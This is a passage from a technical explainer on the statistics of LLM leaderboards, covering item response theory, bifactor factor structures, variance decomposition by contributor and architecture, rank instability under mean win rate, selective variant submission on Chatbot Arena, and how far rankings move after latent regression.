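| Model's accuracy | Test information | Standard error of ability | Standard error of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 × 0.25 = 25 | 0.20 | 5.0 points |
| 95% | 100 × 0.0475 = 4.75 | 0.46 | 2.2 points |

Near the ceiling, estimates of accuracy become more precise while estimates of ability become less precise, because the logistic curve is almost flat there. Going from 50% to 60% accuracy takes an increase in ability of about 0.4, while going from 95% to 99% takes about 1.65. A small uncertainty in accuracy near the top therefore corresponds to a wide range of abilities.

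If every item has difficulty 0, a model that answers 95 of 100 items correctly has an estimated ability of 2.94, with a 95% interval from about 2.0 to 3.8. Reducing the standard error to 0.20 would take about 526 items of the same kind. Nineteen harder items that the model had an even chance of solving would give as much information as the 100 easy ones.

When a model gets a perfect score, the standard error of its accuracy is zero, but the likelihood keeps rising as θ grows, so there is no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. Shrinkage gives a finite estimate, but it depends heavily on the assumed spread of abilities. For 100 correct answers in this example, the most probable ability is about 3.4 if we assume a standard deviation of 1, and about 4.5 if we assume 2.

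When the items are identical, switching to the ability scale adds no evidence for separating the top models, because it stretches the errors along with the differences between models. Suppose two models score 93% and 97% on these 100 items. The gap of 4 points is about 1.3 times its standard error. On the ability scale the gap is 0.89, which is again about 1.3 times its standard error.

Better weighting and better items help. Hofmann and colleagues tracked the model OLMo2-7B through training. Its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items stopped rising consistently over the last 30% of training. Its estimated ability kept rising, but that estimate came from 500 items chosen one at a time, each to give the most information at the current ability estimate.

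They also tested the two changes separately, on six models and six benchmarks. With 500 items per benchmark, the average correlation between training progress and measured performance was 0.79 for accuracy on random items, 0.85 for ability on random items and 0.88 for ability on chosen items. However, estimating ability from random items did not make the curves less noisy. Fluctuation between successive versions was 10.2 for accuracy and 10.9 for ability, and it fell to 4.9 only when the items were also chosen.

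This method needs items that are hard enough. If no model in the original pool solved an item, the data can't show how hard it is, so all such items get roughly the same maximum difficulty. A new model that solves some of them is clearly strong, but its exact ability is uncertain until someone re-estimates the item parameters with stronger models in the pool.

### Comparing six structures

Hardy and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis to compare the bifactor model with five other ways of organising abilities. In this method, researchers specify in advance which factors affect which items, then compare the correlations this would produce between items with those in the data. Ordinary correlations between right-or-wrong answers depend on how hard the items are, so one of the study's two estimation methods used correlations between continuous quantities assumed to underlie the answers.

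For example, suppose every item has a loading of 0.6 on the general factor and 0.4 on its specific factor, both on a standardised scale. The bifactor model then predicts a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 between two items from the same benchmark, and 0.36 between items from different benchmarks. A model with a single general factor would predict the same correlation in both cases, while a model with six unrelated factors would predict no correlation between items from different benchmarks.

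Fitting more than 20,000 items at once was computationally infeasible, and a single small sample might have been unusual by chance. Hardy and colleagues therefore drew a small random set of items from each benchmark, fitted all six structures to the same items, and repeated this 400 times. They then pooled the results, accounting for differences in how easy the draws were to fit.

They measured fit in several ways. One was the comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better a structure reproduces the correlations between items than a model in which no items are correlated. The best possible CFI is 1. They also used the structures to predict held-out answers and scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

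A structure with more parameters can fit better because it is more flexible. To measure this effect, the researchers shuffled the benchmark labels in each draw, so that an item from MATH might be labelled as one from MuSR, and refitted the structures.

| Structure | What it assumes | CFI | CFI with shuffled labels | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
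| Single general factor | One ability for all items | 0.76 | Same, as it uses no labels | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | A general ability that affects answers only through the benchmark abilities | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | One ability per benchmark, possibly related | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | A general ability plus unrelated specific ones | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | A general ability plus specific ones that may be related | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

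Independent factors predict answers almost as well as the bifactor model, even though they fit the correlations between benchmarks very badly. This is because an AI model's results on other mathematics items are often sufficient to predict whether it will solve a new one. The prediction test is therefore weak evidence for or against a general factor. The evidence for one comes from the correlations, which independent factors cannot explain.

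The correlated bifactor model has the best CFI but predicts poorly. Hardy and colleagues consider the more flexible structures prone to overfitting, meaning that they also fit accidental patterns in the data. Unstable estimation may also have contributed, because a drop in AUC from 0.95 to 0.73 is surprisingly large when correlated factors include independent factors as a special case.

The researchers chose the bifactor model because it fit fairly well, predicted well, and had a simple structure that is easy to interpret. They treated the correlated version as an upper limit on what a more flexible model could achieve. Their choice was partly a judgment call, since the correlated version did better on statistical tests in every draw. Psychometricians have also found that bifactor models can overstate the general factor in human data.

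The benchmarks themselves seem to explain only a small part of the pattern. Moving from a single general factor to the bifactor model raises the CFI from 0.76 to 0.84. When the benchmark labels are shuffled, it still rises to 0.80, so nearly half of the improvement comes from the bifactor model's flexibility alone.

None of the six structures met the conventional thresholds for good fit on CFI (0.95) or on a measure of the average error in the predicted correlations. All except the independent-factors structure met the threshold on a third measure, misfit per degree of freedom. Such thresholds come mostly from simulations with 200 to 500 test-takers and fewer than 30 items, and Hardy and colleagues argue that they don't transfer well to thousands of models. The bifactor model is best seen as a useful approximation. The researchers later extended it with a regression on model size and other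 characteristics.

Other studies have also found a strong general factor, mostly by analysing benchmark scores instead of single answers. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Researchers agree less about which other factors are needed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes two earlier analyses. One used three correlated factors to model data from 29 models, but the fit fell short of the usual thresholds. The other found a general factor and a second one that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge. The number of factors probably depends on which models and benchmarks the researchers include.

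### Items that stay correlated

All these estimates assume local independence, which means that once we know a model's abilities, its answer to one item gives no further information about its answer to another. This assumption lets us multiply the probabilities of separate answers to get the likelihood.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that the independence assumption can fail even without memory between items. Language models usually answer each benchmark item in a fresh session, but two items can still depend on a factor that the statistical model leaves out.

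Answer format is one possible factor. Suppose models differ in how reliably they write answers in the form the marking program expects. If z is this reliability and two items depend on it with weights w₁ and w₂, it adds w₁w₂ × Var(z) to the covariance between the items, even if their content is unrelated. The leaderboard's old mathematics marking could have had this effect, because a model that put its answers in boxes could lose marks on many items.

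Hardy and colleagues looked for such leftover correlations in every structure. For each pair of items, they calculated how much the fit would improve if the structure allowed an extra correlation between those two, and roughly how large that correlation would be. Averaging over the draws showed which patterns were stable and which depended on a few particular items.

All six structures left correlations between items unexplained. They generally underestimated how closely items from different benchmarks were related, but overestimated the relationship between MuSR and IFEval items. The method can detect a leftover correlation but not its cause, which could be similar content, a common format or something else.

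Li and colleagues found much less dependence. They fitted a separate ability to each of five older benchmarks and checked whether the remaining errors were correlated. The average correlation was between 0.002 and 0.011, and at most about 2% of item pairs exceeded a common warning level of 0.20. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues looked only within benchmarks. A separate ability for each benchmark can account for whatever its items have in common, including a shared format, while Hardy and colleagues also had to explain relationships between benchmarks.

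Dependence between items makes the usual intervals too narrow, as with DROP's questions about a shared passage. Suppose the 100 items in the earlier example were 50 pairs of near-duplicates. At 50% accuracy, the formula would still give a standard error of 0.20, but the true standard error would be about 0.28.

Li and colleagues' short tests allow a rough check on such intervals. In one version, a test normally ended once the reported standard error fell to 0.1. If that figure were right, the estimates should have differed from the full-test estimates by about 0.08 on average. The actual average difference was 0.064 on TruthfulQA and 0.084 on ARC, but between 0.150 and 0.157 on GSM8K, WinoGrande and HellaSwag. Some of the excess may arise because the short and full tests used different estimation methods. Even so, the reported standard errors seem to have been too small on those last three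 benchmarks.

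## How does the mix of submitted models shape the ranking?

A model's place in a table depends on which other models people submitted. On a leaderboard that sorts by a plain average, as Hugging Face's did, a new entry never changes the order of two existing ones, though it can push both down. Under some other ranking rules, a new entry can make two existing models swap places even though neither model's scores have changed.

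### Many entries from a few base models

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many contributors start from one that someone else has released. They may fine-tune it (continue its training on new data), merge it with other models (combine their weights), or quantize it (store its weights with fewer digits to save memory). Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are variants like these, descended from a small number of base models.

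Some entries were almost the same model. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) reproduces the top of the leaderboard's first version, which included MoMo-70B-lora-1.8.4-DPO and MoMo-70B-lora-1.8.5-DPO, whose names differ by one digit.

Near-copies make ranks harder to interpret. A model ranks 31st if the only entries above it are 30 fine-tunes of one base model.

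Ten fine-tunes of one model share most of its strengths and weaknesses, so they provide less information than ten unrelated models. An analysis of the pool that treats them as independent makes its results look too precise and biases them toward the model families that people copy most. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication.

### Splitting the variance by source

Hardy and colleagues used generalizability theory to find out how much these origins matter. Lee Cronbach and other psychologists set out the theory in 1972 for educational and psychological tests. It treats each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the benchmark, and an interaction, which is how far the model's score on that benchmark is above or below the sum of the other three.

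The table below shows two imaginary models, first without and then with an interaction:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, no interaction | 45 | 25 | 35 |
| Model B, no interaction | 35 | 15 | 25 |
| Model A, with interaction | 53 | 17 | 35 |
| Model B, with interaction | 27 | 23 | 25 |

In the first two rows, the benchmarks differ in difficulty by 20 points, twice the difference between the models. This affects both models equally, so A leads by 10 points on each benchmark. In the last two rows, A does 8 points better than expected on the easy benchmark and 8 points worse on the hard one, and B does the opposite. B now leads on the hard benchmark, so a leaderboard that used only that benchmark would rank B above A.

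Difficulty cancels out of a comparison only when the models take the same tests. If we had only A's result on the hard benchmark and B's on the easy one, B would appear 10 points ahead even without an interaction.

With thousands of models, we can estimate how large each kind of part typically is. Hardy and colleagues analysed the normalised score of each submission on each benchmark and grouped the scores in four ways:

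- **Benchmark:** one of the six tests.
- **Architecture:** the base family and its generation, in 119 groups.
- **Contributor:** the account that submitted the model, combined with whether the model and its base were still available, in 878 groups.
- **Deployment:** the kind of tuning, the use of a chat template, merging, numerical precision and similar choices, in 61 groups.

Their statistical model gives each group its own deviation from the average, and does the same for combinations of groups, such as one architecture on one benchmark. It assumes that the deviations of each kind follow a bell curve around zero and estimates the variance of each curve. Dividing by the total gives the shares:

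| Source of variance | Share | Effect on the order of models |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% | None, if all models take the same benchmarks |
| Contributor | 8.6% | Same direction on every benchmark |
| Architecture | 4.2% | Same direction on every benchmark |
| Deployment | 1.9% | Same direction on every benchmark |
| Combinations of the last three | 12.5% | Same direction on every benchmark |
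| Combinations that include the benchmark | 14.8% | Can reverse the order between benchmarks |
| Residual | 15.0% | Depends on what it contains |

Benchmark difficulty is by far the largest source of variance, and it has no effect on the ranking. Deployment accounts for 1.9% of the variance on its own, and its interaction with the benchmark accounts for another 4.9%. So the choice of tuning mostly moves models up on some benchmarks and down on others.

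The combination of architecture, contributor and deployment has the largest share of any combination, at 8.0%. Few accounts submit the same architecture with the same tuning many times, so this term partly reflects the individual model. Most possible combinations never occur in the data, which makes the shares of complex combinations uncertain, and Hardy and colleagues treat those shares only as descriptive.

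### How reliable is the order?

Generalizability theory turns these shares into a reliability coefficient between 0 and 1. The numerator is the variance that separates models consistently across benchmarks. The denominator adds the variance that can reorder them:

reliability = consistent variance / (consistent variance + error variance)

The consistent part is everything in the table that doesn't involve the benchmark, apart from the residual: 8.6 + 4.2 + 1.9 + 12.5 = 27.2%. The error consists of the interactions with the benchmark and the residual. Averaging over n benchmarks divides both by n, if they vary independently from one benchmark to the next. The coefficients below come from putting the published shares into the formula and are not results that the study itself reports:

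| Number of benchmarks | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.2 / (27.2 + 29.8) | 0.48 |
| 2 | 27.2 / (27.2 + 14.9) | 0.65 |
| 6 | 27.2 / (27.2 + 5.0) | 0.85 |
| 12 | 27.2 / (27.2 + 2.5) | 0.92 |

A reliability of 0.85 means that if we built a second suite of six similar benchmarks, its composite scores should correlate with the first suite's at about 0.85.

The reliability figure of 0.85 depends on how we treat the residual. The statistical model has no separate term for each submission. If one account submits a small and a large model with the same architecture and tuning, the large one may do better on all six benchmarks, and that difference ends up in the residual and doesn't average out. If the whole residual were of this kind and we counted it as error, the reliability with six benchmarks would be 27.2 / (27.2 + 2.5 + 15.0) = 0.61. But someone ranking individual models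 would want to count a consistent difference between them as signal, which would make the reliability about 0.94. We can't tell from the shares alone how much of the residual is consistent, so 0.85 is a reasonable but imprecise middle figure.

The choice of benchmarks accounts for 5.0% of the total variance of about 348 squared points, or about 17 squared points, so it gives a composite score a standard error of about 4.2 points. For the gap between two models, the standard error is about 5.9 points. The six-point gap between first and second place at the launch was too large to come from the sampling of items, but it is only about one standard error if we want to know which model would lead on another six similar benchmarks.

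The reliability coefficient also depends on how widely the models in the pool differ. The estimate of 0.85 applies to a pool that ranges from very weak models to strong ones. In a group of leading models whose consistent differences are half as large, the variance from those differences would be a quarter of 27.2%, or 6.8%. With the same error, reliability would fall to 6.8 / (6.8 + 5.0) = 0.58. Adding many weak models to a leaderboard would raise its reliability without making it better at separating the top ten.

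### Reliable for which claim?

A leaderboard can be reliable for one purpose but not another. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that reliability depends on what we want to rank, which conditions the ranking should hold across, and how the evaluation was set up. Their data come from AI agents, where ranking complete systems is a different task from ranking the models inside them.

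For someone using the Open LLM Leaderboard to find the best architecture, contributor and deployment are sources of error, because a good result may reflect a skilful contributor instead of a good base model. With one submission per architecture, each from a different contributor with a different deployment, the same shares give a reliability of only 4.2 / (4.2 + 23.0 + 5.0) = 0.13. Averaging 20 such submissions for every architecture would raise it to about 0.69.

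The shares also show how much pseudo-replication reduces the information in the pool. The composite scores of two submissions that share only their architecture correlate at about 0.15 on these six benchmarks. This correlation is weak, but each architecture group has 36 submissions on average. For groups of equal size m and a correlation r, n submissions provide as much information about the pool's average score as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. By this formula, the 4,281 submissions with a known size are equivalent to only about 700 independent ones. Even that figure is probably too high, because the real groups are unequal and many entries also share a contributor.

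### What the contributor share means

Contributors account for about twice as much variance as architectures, but the data don't show that the person who tunes a model matters more than the model they start from. The contributors' share also reflects training data, computing budget, skill, and how well each account documents its models. Documentation matters because, from January 2024, Hugging Face moved models without a description or a licence into a "deleted" category, so a model's availability depends partly on its documentation. Hardy and colleagues warn against interpreting the contributors' share as a causal effect of persons.

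Whether this variance is signal or noise again depends on the question. Hardy and colleagues suggest that people comparing architectures should treat it as noise and widen their uncertainty accordingly, while those looking for good training methods should study it. They also estimated that, after controlling for model size and deployment, contributors typically account for 3.0% of the variance in latent abilities. This isn't directly comparable with the 8.6%, which is a share of the variance in observed scores, including differences in benchmark difficulty.

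They checked the order of the shares in two ways. First, they made the groups finer and coarser, using only the four main sources and no combinations:

| | Finest groups | Groups used above | Coarsest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 46.4% | 47.2% | 46.8% |
| Contributor | 15.8% | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| Architecture | 11.0% | 10.1% | 9.2% |
| Deployment | 2.3% | 3.8% | 3.5% |

The order stayed the same each time. The study also makes the stronger claim that contributors consistently account for more than architecture and deployment combined. This check doesn't fully support that claim, because architecture and deployment add up to 13.9% in the middle column, slightly more than the contributor share.

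The second check was a Bayesian estimate of each share. The 95% ranges were 3% to 13% for contributors and 2% to 10% for architecture, so the gap between those two is uncertain. The range for benchmarks was much wider, from 25% to 79%, because there are only six benchmarks.

### How much is linked to size

The models in the pool also differ greatly in size, and larger models tend to score higher. Hardy and colleagues added the logarithm of parameter count to the analysis and let its effect vary across benchmarks, contributors, architectures and deployments. They calculated that about 40% of the variance in scores is linked to size.

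That figure includes all the differences in how strongly scores rise with size. A single trend shared by all models accounts for only 13.5% on the study's own measure, or 26% excluding differences in benchmark difficulty.

The 40% also depends on where the analysis sets zero on its logarithmic size scale, which is at one billion parameters. If a contributor's models gain more than usual from size, a typical model of several billion parameters already has an advantage from that steeper slope, and the analysis counts all of it as linked to size. Setting zero at the average size would leave the fit unchanged but move most of that advantage to the contributor. Based on the published figures, the size-linked share would then be about 18%. Both numbers correctly describe the same fitted model, so neither is a good measure of how important size is on its own.

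### When a third model changes the order of two others

So far, the other models in the pool have affected a model's position and the statistics, but not whether it ranks above a particular rival. They can also affect that when the operator ranks by mean win rate. This method computes the share of other models that a model beats on each task, then averages the shares over tasks. Operators like it because it removes differences in scale, so a task with widely spread scores counts no more than one with closely packed scores.

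Suppose A scores 90 and 60 on two tasks, and B scores 80 and 70. Their averages are equal, and each beats the other once, so they are tied by either method. Now a third model enters:

| Third model's scores | Win rates of A on the two tasks | Win rates of B on the two tasks | Mean win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 and 50 | 100% and 50% | 0% and 100% | A 75%, B 50% |
| 50 and 65 | 100% and 0% | 50% and 100% | A 50%, B 75% |

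A ranks above B with the first newcomer but below B with the second, even though each newcomer finishes last and the scores of A and B stay the same. Each newcomer affects their order because it scores between A and B on one task, which makes that task count for more.

Near-copies make this worse. If both newcomers enter, A and B are tied again. But if someone submits ten slightly different versions of the first newcomer, A's mean win rate rises to 92% and B's falls to 54%. A popular base model with many fine-tunes can therefore determine the order of two unrelated models.

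A developer could exploit this. With n models and m tasks, a model that overtakes k rivals on one task raises its own mean win rate by k/((n − 1)m) and lowers that of each overtaken rival by 1/((n − 1)m), even though the rivals' scores haven't changed. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyzes how a developer could reach first place this way. The developer has to find a single set of tasks on which the gains are large enough against every competitor.

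### Arrow's theorem and the cost of variety

The principle that mean win rate violates is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires the order of A and B to depend only on how the tasks rank A against B. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that no voting system based on rankings can satisfy this principle together with a few other reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt applied the theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three tasks and three models, no method that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

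- No single task decides every comparison.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the final ranking.
- Other models do not affect the order of two models.
- The method works for every possible set of task rankings.

Mean win rate meets the first two conditions and fails the third.

To find out how often this happens in practice, Zhang and Hardt tested eleven benchmarks that ranked by win rate, including several from HELM, a large evaluation suite. They took the top fifth of the models, then searched for the set of weaker models that would most change the order of that top fifth. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one leading model moved by at least half the length of the list.

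This is a worst case, since the search looked for harmful combinations. The lists were also short. Seven of the benchmarks had only 26 models, so the top fifth was a list of about five, and half its length was two places.

Adding models to a leaderboard that ranks by average score doesn't change the order of the existing ones, but noisy labels can. Replacing half of the labels in one task with random ones halves every model's advantage over chance on that task. The models keep their order on that task, but the task has half as much influence on the average. Zhang and Hardt searched for the amounts of noise that would change the ranking most. Among the top 100 models on the first Open LLM Leaderboard, they reversed the order of 54% of pairs when allowed to randomise nearly all of a task's labels, and 13% when they had to keep at least half of the labels in each task.

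They also found that benchmarks were more sensitive to such changes when their tasks ranked the models more differently. The correlation was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores (measured by the share of reversed pairs) and 0.61 for those that use win rates. This fits the variance shares above. If every task ranks the models the same way, the method of combining tasks hardly affects the overall ranking. When models have different strengths, the ranking depends on how much weight each strength gets, and under mean win rate those weights depend partly on which other models are included.

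### Duplicates and selective submission in arenas

On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, other models are part of the test itself. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model i beats model j is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βᵢ − βⱼ)))

where β is a model's strength. This is the Rasch model with an opponent in place of an item. Because the formula accounts for how strong each opponent is, a model gains nothing from facing weak ones, and in theory extra copies of a rival make no difference. That holds only if strength is a single quantity. If a model does unusually well against one family's style of answer, every additional variant of that family in the arena helps it.

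A bigger concern is that a company can submit many variants and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Google tested ten and Amazon seven in the first three months of 2025. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

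To see how much a second submission could help, they submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

The gap between the identical copies is what we would expect from chance. Each score's interval extended about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 if these are 95% intervals. Picking the better of two identical copies would then overstate the score by about 6 points on average, and picking the best of 27 would overstate it by about 22. More votes per variant would reduce both overstatements.

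Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage and reported larger effects, but they give inconsistent sizes, with about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, objects that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve without using the Bradley–Terry model, so the result depends entirely on the curve's width. The reply reports a simulation of 50 identical submissions in which the differences were negligible and the effect was at most about a tenth of the claimed size.

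The two sides are partly answering different questions. The reply concerns identical copies, but companies test variants that differ, as the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B did. Some of the gain from choosing among variants is real, because the company releases a model that voters prefer, and only the part due to luck makes the published score misleading.

LMArena's operators responded that the ranking includes only the model that a company finally releases, The Decoder reported. That doesn't remove the problem, since the company's choice of model may depend on a lucky score. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that all providers may test several variants and that the bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. The operators also promised to mark a score as provisional until the model receives 2,000 votes after its release, if the company had tested more than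 ten variants at once.

If the old votes still count, new votes reduce the bias but don't remove it. With 2,000 votes from before the release and 2,000 from after it, half of the bias would remain. Using only votes from after the release would remove it.

Removing models can also make the ranking less reliable. Singh and colleagues found that the arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to voters, while its official list of retired models had 47. Meanwhile, the mix of prompts changed, with the share in Russian, for example, rising from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model keeps the rating it earned on the old mix, and newer models may be connected to it only through a chain of comparisons with other models. If the chain breaks, the models split into two groups, and the data no longer determine the gap between them. Adding 100 points to every model in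 one group would not change the votes that the formula predicts.

### Which models calibrate the items

The mix of submitted models also affects ability estimates based on individual answers, because the difficulty and discrimination of the items are estimated from the same models' answers.

Part of this dependence is harmless. Suppose the new pool has an average ability one standard deviation higher than the old pool and half the spread. An item that had difficulty 1 on the old scale now has difficulty 0, and its discrimination is halved. The scale has shifted and stretched, but every probability and the order of the models stay the same. Only statements such as "two standard deviations above average" change their meaning.

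This works only if the same item parameters, apart from the change of scale, fit both pools, and often they won't. Suppose 90 of 100 models descend from one base model, and half of those have had extra training in mathematics. The main difference within the pool is then whether a model has had that training. The same models will tend to solve the items it helps with, so the software will give those items a high discrimination. In another pool, different items might separate the models best.

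Changing the pool of models can reverse a ranking, because the two-parameter model weights correct answers by discrimination, which is estimated from the pool. In the earlier example, two models each solved two of four equally difficult items, and the one that solved the more discriminating pair got the higher estimate. If a different pool gave the other pair the higher discriminations, the order would flip, even with the same answers. So these estimates can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives too. Holding the item parameters fixed prevents a new model from causing such a reversal, but the original pool still determines the weights. The Rasch model avoids the problem by weighting all items equally, but its assumption that they discriminate equally often fits the data badly.

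When Hardy and colleagues estimate how abilities depend on size and tuning, they include a term for each contributor group, so that 50 models from one account don't count as 50 independent observations. The main version of this analysis has no such term for the base family, so fine-tunes of one base model by different accounts still count as independent once size and tuning are accounted for. Their comparison of six possible structures of ability includes neither term.

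They repeatedly drew random sets of items but always used the same models, so the resulting uncertainty reflects only the choice of items, not of models. They acknowledge that the variance shares and the strength of the general factor depend on the leaderboard, and that its models are not representative of language models as a whole. Repeating the estimation with one entry per base family, or leaving out one large family at a time, could show how much the mix of models matters.

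## How far do ranks move once noise and composition are controlled?

When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by estimated general ability instead of composite score, the leaderboard's order stayed mostly the same, but only one model from the original top 1% remained in the top 1%. They used a latent regression, which estimates together the models' abilities and how those abilities depend on size, tuning and contributor.

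### Latent regression step by step

The first part is the answer model. The study uses the bifactor formula, with one general ability and six benchmark-specific ones. With this formula alone, we assume that all abilities are drawn from the same bell curve, so a 1-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model have the same expected ability before we look at their answers.

The second part replaces that common expectation with a regression:

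ability = intercept + size effect × log₁₀(parameters) + tuning effects + contributor effect + remainder

Each of the seven abilities has its own equation of this kind. The tuning effects cover labels such as "chat model" or "merge", and whether the evaluation used a chat template. The remainder is the difference between a model and others with the same size, tuning and contributor.

The statistical model treats contributor effects as random effects, which are draws from a bell curve centered on zero. If two accounts show the same average advantage, but one has two submissions and the other has fifty, the model estimates the first account's effect as closer to zero because there is less evidence for it.

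Estimating the abilities and the effect of model size together avoids understating that effect. Ability estimates from a short test shrink toward the overall average, so an ordinary regression run on them afterwards gives too small an effect. For example, Hardy and colleagues estimate that general ability rises by 1.05 units for each tenfold increase in parameters. If shrinkage pulled every ability estimate 20% of the way to the average, the two-step method would give an increase of only 0.84.

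The software repeatedly draws plausible abilities for every model given the current item parameters and regression effects, then adjusts those parameters and effects slightly to make the observed answers more probable. As in their comparison of structures, the researchers fitted the statistical model to small random draws of items from each benchmark, this time 500 of them.

Each fit gives every model an ability estimate and a standard error. The researchers combined the 500 estimates in an average weighted by precision, 1/SE². Suppose one draw of items gives a model an ability of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.5, and another gives 1.6 with a standard error of 1.0. The weights are 4 and 1, so the combined estimate is (4 × 1.0 + 1 × 1.6) / 5 = 1.12.

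As a side effect, this weighting lowers the combined estimates of very strong models. When such a model happens to solve nearly every item in a draw, its estimate from that draw is high but imprecise, so the draw gets little weight. Draws in which it makes a few more mistakes get more weight. Since this happens to all very strong models, it probably compresses the top of the scale more than it reorders it.

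### The new order

Hardy and colleagues compared the ranking by general ability with the original leaderboard:

- Spearman's ρ was 0.86 and Kendall's τ was 0.66. A third measure of association, the distance correlation, was 0.82.
- One model from the original top 1% was still in the top 1%.
- About 90% of models "remain within the top decile".
- 64% of the bottom 1% stayed in the bottom 1%.

With 4,281 models, 1% is about 43, so some 42 of the leading models dropped out of the top group.

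The statement about the top decile is ambiguous. It could mean that 90% of the original top 1%, or about 39 of the 43 leaders, were still in the top 10% (the top 428). It could also mean that 90% of the original top 10% stayed there.

### Is this more than ordinary scatter?

Two rankings that correlate at 0.86 will usually disagree about some of the leaders. To judge whether losing 42 of 43 leaders is surprising, we need to know how many would leave if the disagreement were spread evenly through the table. The study doesn't report that number, so the calculation below is an independent check on its result.

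Convert each model's two ranks into positions on a standard bell curve, and assume that the pairs of positions follow a bivariate normal distribution. This uses only the ranks, so the shape of the original score distribution doesn't matter. A Spearman correlation of 0.86 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of

r = 2 × sin(π × 0.86 / 6) = 0.87

The top 1% begins 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If a model's original position is x, its adjusted position follows a bell curve with mean 0.87x and standard deviation √(1 − 0.87²) = 0.49. Its chance of staying in the top 1% is therefore the chance that this curve gives a value above 2.33:

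| Original rank among 4,281 | Position x | Chance of staying in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| About 43rd | 2.33 | 27% |
| About 21st | 2.58 | 43% |
| About 6th | 3.00 | 72% |
| 1st | About 3.5 | About 93% |

Averaged over the whole top 1%, the chance is about 48%, so we would expect about 21 of the 43 to stay. The same method gives expected values for the other results:

| Result | Expected with evenly spread scatter | Reported |
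|---|---|---|
| Original top 1% still in the top 1% | 48% | One model, about 2% |
| Original top 1% still in the top 10% | 97% | About 90%, if this is what the study means |
| Original top 10% still in the top 10% | 65% | About 90%, if this is what the study means |
| Original bottom 1% still in the bottom 1% | 48% | 64% |

The top changed far more than we would expect from evenly spread scatter, and the bottom changed somewhat less. The table also makes the first meaning of the 90% more plausible, because the second would require the top decile to be much more stable than the overall correlation suggests, with almost complete turnover among its highest ranks.

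The study's reported coefficients are almost the same as those expected under evenly spread scatter, where a Spearman coefficient of 0.86 goes with a Kendall coefficient of 0.67 and a distance correlation of 0.83. The reported Kendall coefficient of 0.66 is therefore not a sign of localized disruption, although the study cites it as one, and none of the three coefficients is evidence that anything unusual happened at the top.

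Random reshuffling among the leading models might not be enough to explain the turnover either. If 39 of the 43 leaders had landed at random places within the top 428, about four of them would have been in the top 43. Only one was. That isn't very unlikely by chance, but it is weak evidence that the adjustment pushes the leaders down systematically.

The 42 displacements may not be independent, because variants of one base model tend to move together. If most of the 43 leaders came from one or two families, a single change in how the statistical model treats those families could have displaced nearly all of them. The collapse would still be real, but it would amount to one or two events instead of 42.

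### Three changes at once

Hardy and colleagues conclude that top positions are substantially sensitive to "ecosystem noise". However, the new ranking differs from the old one in at least three ways. It replaces the composite with the general factor, uses size and tuning to inform each estimate, and includes a contributor effect. The rank comparison doesn't show how much each change affected the ranks.

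The researchers could have separated some of these effects, because they fitted every draw of items twice, once with the bifactor model alone and once with the regression added. Their appendix describes percentile ranks from both fits, but the results section reports only one set of rank changes. Comparing the composite with the general factor from the bifactor-only fit would show the effect of changing the target, and comparing the general factors from the two fits would show the effect of the regression.

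We can at least estimate how much item sampling could have contributed. The variance shares imply that composite scores in this pool have a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, and the standard error from item sampling is about 0.7 points, so this noise makes up about 0.4% of the variance in composite scores. Without it, the ranking would correlate with the original at more than 0.99, and about 40 of the 43 leaders would keep their places.

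This is consistent with *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025), which notes that measurement error becomes negligible on long enough tests. Benchmarks with thousands of items are very long by the standards of human testing. If "noise" means luck in which items were drawn, controlling for it hardly changes this ranking.

Ranking models by general ability instead of the composite could move ranks much more. The composite score includes skills that help on only one of these six benchmarks. For instance, a model that improves only at following formatting instructions gains on the composite but barely in general ability.

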